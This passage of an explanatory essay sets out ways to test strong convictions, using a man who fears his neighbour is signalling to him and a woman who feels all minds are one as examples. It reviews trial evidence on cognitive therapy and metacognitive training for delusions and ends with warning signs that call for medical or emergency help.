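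The belief may also have caused the state, since anyone who thought a neighbour was watching him would sleep badly. The man should find out which came first, perhaps by checking whether he was sending messages at four in the morning before he first mentioned the porch light. An abnormal state doesn't make a belief false, and neither does a cause in the brain. Some people with delusions are sober and well rested, so a normal state doesn't rule out delusion.

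The woman may do worse than the man on this test. Her certainty is more suspect than his if she had her experience on the fifth day of a fast and he has been sleeping normally.

### Come back to it later

A person can test a conviction by writing down how sure she is, putting the note away, and rating the belief again later without looking at the first figure. The wait has to outlast the state she was in at the first rating. One night may be enough after a late party, but a psychotic illness can last for months. Her certainty may have faded by the second rating, as it did for the writers who rated their own ideas again after six months.

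If a conviction hasn't faded over time, that is little evidence that it is true. In *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021) recruited 130 patients who had believed for at least three months that others meant to harm them. The patients were still 87% sure on average, and about a third were 100% sure. Going over a belief every day may even strengthen it, because repeated claims seem truer.

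The woman can wait for years without harm. The man is frightened, so he will probably think about the signals daily. He should wait only if he isn't getting worse and can promise not to confront the neighbour in the meantime.

### Ask someone who gains nothing by agreeing

Other people's agreement is stronger evidence when they could easily have disagreed. Valentine wrote that people who had had a kenshō understood him easily, but he may have decided that they had had one partly because they understood him. The woman's meditation teacher has a reason to agree with her, so agreement from a friend who is embarrassed by religion would be better evidence. The man can't learn much from the neighbour or an online forum of fellow believers, but an electrician who comes to look at the light has no stake in the matter.

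It helps to show the other person only the first column and ask what they make of it. Someone who reads "the porch light flickered at ten past eleven" may suggest a loose bulb, which the man can check. Someone who reads the woman's first column can tell her whether her conclusion follows from it, but knows no more than she does about whether minds are one.

People with no stake in a belief can be wrong about it too, especially if they rely on someone who has one, as the doctors did when they trusted the denials of the husband with a secret second marriage.

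### Say in advance what would change your mind

The man might agree to consider his suspicion unlikely if an electrician finds a loose connection and repairing it stops the flickering. He should put that promise in writing and give it to someone who will hold him to it. People can defeat the test by setting a condition that nobody could meet, such as searching every house in the street, or by finding a reason afterwards why the result doesn't count. When a person keeps needing new reasons of that kind, the belief is doubtful.

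Even people with firm delusions can often imagine being wrong. At the start of the trial by Freeman and colleagues, patients put the chance that they were mistaken at about 20% on average.

A woman convinced that all minds are one may find that nothing would change her mind. Since her belief is not as obvious to everyone as a simple sum, this suggests that it never rested on evidence, and it would be more accurate for her to call it an outlook or a hope than knowledge.

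### Look back at your earlier convictions

A person can recalibrate her confidence by listing only those past convictions that arrived in a similar way and have since proved right or wrong. People tend to remember the times they were right, so it is worth asking a relative to recall her certainties from five years ago.

The man might discover that he was once equally sure that a colleague, and before that a landlord, was reading his letters, and that neither suspicion held up. That would be strong evidence against his present suspicion. The woman might find that some of her insights from earlier retreats were right, such as her sense that a friend was in trouble. This is a reason to listen to her hunches about friends, but it is almost no evidence about the nature of minds.

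The man's belief is much easier to test than the woman's, but he may be much less able to test it. She can go through all eight steps calmly and still not know whether her belief is true. An honest test would probably refute his belief. But he is frightened, and whatever makes the light look like a signal to him may make the electrician's visit look like one too, so he may need someone to help him.

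### What happens when therapists help

In cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, the patient and therapist usually look at how the patient interprets events, consider other explanations and test them. *Cognitive behavioural therapy for the treatment of schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Berendsen, Berendse and colleagues, 2024), a review of 26 meta-analyses, reports an effect on delusions of about 0.36 standard deviations at the end of treatment. At that effect size, the average treated patient would do better than about 64% of the patients in the comparison groups. The evidence for a lasting benefit is weak or inconsistent.

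Some researchers doubt that the effect is even that large. Laws (2016), in *Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for psychosis (CBTp) show a sustainable effect*, re-analysed a meta-analysis by Mehl, Werner and Lincoln. In the nine trials where the people rating the delusions did not know which patients had had the therapy, the effect was 0.13 and could have been due to chance. In the other four trials it was 0.65. According to *Tailoring Cognitive Behavioral Therapy to Subtypes of Voice-Hearing*, Jauhar and colleagues found a similar gap for delusions and hallucinations together, 0.08 against 0.57, though other researchers have criticised how they judged which trials were blind. In the trials that Laws re-examined, the therapy also did no better than other kinds of regular contact with a therapist.

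The trial by Freeman and colleagues is a strong answer to these doubts, because its assessors were blind and its comparison group also saw a therapist. The same nine psychologists gave both treatments, in about 20 sessions over six months. Half the patients had befriending, or friendly conversation about everyday topics. The others had the Feeling Safe Programme, in which they chose modules on problems such as worry, poor sleep or low self-confidence. Most also completed a module in which they tested whether they were safe by going into situations they feared without their usual precautions, which for the man might mean taking down the foil.

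| | Feeling Safe: before | Feeling Safe: after 6 months | Befriending: before | Befriending: after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction in the delusion | 87% | 49% | 86% | 60% |
| Patients less than 50% sure | 0% | 51% | 0% | 35% |
| Chance they gave to being mistaken | 19% | 48% | 20% | 37% |

After adjustment for differences at the start, conviction fell by 10.7 points more with Feeling Safe, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20. The researchers report this as a large effect, 0.86 standard deviations, but they divided by the spread of scores at the start, when every patient had to be at least 60% sure. Scores were much more spread out by the end, and dividing by that spread gives an effect of only about 0.34. The difference in the share of patients who were less than 50% sure could have been due to chance. The difference in conviction after a year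 could also have been due to chance, although delusions were still less severe overall with Feeling Safe.

Befriending alone was followed by a fall of 26 points. Some of that fall may be due to the passage of time, since there was no group without a therapist for comparison.

Only one patient completed the module on reasoning. Changes in how readily patients jumped to conclusions accounted for less than 1% of the treatment's advantage in reducing conviction, while their greater readiness to think they might be mistaken accounted for 94%. The 94% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who becomes less sure of a belief will also say she is more likely to be wrong. Still, these patients became less certain mainly without any training in logic. Sleeping better, worrying less and going outside may have done more to reduce their certainty.

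Trials of therapies that target a single cause of delusions have had mixed results. *Effects of SlowMo, a Blended Digital Therapy Targeting Reasoning, on Paranoia* reports a trial with 361 people. Compared with usual care, therapy for hasty reasoning reduced the main measure of paranoia after 12 weeks but not after 24, though some other measures improved at both points. In 2026, Mehl and colleagues compared 25 therapy sessions on emotions and self-esteem with a waiting list in 94 patients. The treated patients worried less and slept better, but the improvement in their delusions, 0.45 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect.

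Panayi, Berry and colleagues (2026), in *An Updated Systematic Review and Meta‐Synthesis of Service User's Experiences*, still call the efficacy of CBT for psychosis modest. *Efficacy of a 6-month supported online programme (Feeling Safer)* sets out plans for a larger test of the Feeling Safe approach, a trial of an online version with 484 patients.

Metacognitive training teaches people about the thinking errors that go with psychosis without addressing their own delusions, which may provoke less resistance. *Sex differences in neurocognitive response to metacognitive training in first-episode psychosis* describes a typical course of eight weekly one-hour sessions in groups of four to eight people. Two sessions cover jumping to conclusions, and others cover changing one's beliefs, memory errors and reading other people's emotions.

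Meinhart, Sauvé and colleagues (2025) reviewed the meta-analyses in *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)*. Three of the five that looked at delusions found a significant benefit, the largest being 0.64 standard deviations in a meta-analysis of 24 studies. But the individual studies varied a great deal, the evidence met only the lowest grade for a significant result, and no meta-analysis reached moderate quality. One of the reviewers, Steffen Moritz, developed the training. *Effectiveness of Cognitive and Behavioral Interventions in the Treatment of Schizophrenia* gives a typical effect on delusions and hallucinations of 0.48 for metacognitive training and 0.31 for CBT, though these figures come from separate sets of trials rather than a direct comparison.

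Metacognitive training may help most when patients are most certain of their own judgements. *Baseline cognitive insight moderates the efficacy of metacognitive training for psychosis* (Goncalves, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026) combined data from 13 studies of 614 patients, using a questionnaire on which patients rated how far they trusted their own judgements. Among the third who were most certain at the start, the training reduced self-certainty by 0.52 standard deviations more than the comparison treatments. Among the least certain third, it made almost no difference. The changes were modest in absolute terms, and the questionnaire relied on people with impaired judgement to rate their own judgement. The analysis also doesn't show whether becoming less certain in general made patients less certain of their delusions.

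### When to see a doctor

Some people should stop testing the belief and get medical help. These are the clearest signs:

- The person has hardly slept for several nights, especially if he doesn't feel tired.
- He hears voices, or many unrelated things seem to carry messages for him.
- The conviction came on with a fever, a head injury, a seizure, a new medicine or a recreational drug.
- He can no longer work, eat properly or look after himself.
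- Several people who know him well say that he has changed.

If he is thinking of killing himself, or of attacking someone to protect himself, he needs emergency help that day. So does anyone who suddenly becomes confused and has a fever. Meinhart and colleagues cite lifetime suicide rates as high as 10% in schizophrenia, and note that American and British guidelines recommend antipsychotic drugs as the first treatment. Nearly all the patients in the Feeling Safe trial were already taking an antipsychotic, so the trial does not show that therapy can replace medication.

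A doctor can check the man for an infection or a drug reaction, which reasoning would not reveal, and treatment may restore the judgement he needs to test his belief. He doesn't have to accept that he is deluded before he goes. He can say that he is frightened and hasn't slept, which is true whether or not he is right about the neighbour.

A woman who believes that all minds are one doesn't need a doctor for that reason alone. But if she has been awake for four nights and has started giving away her savings, she should see one at once, even though nobody can show that her belief is false.
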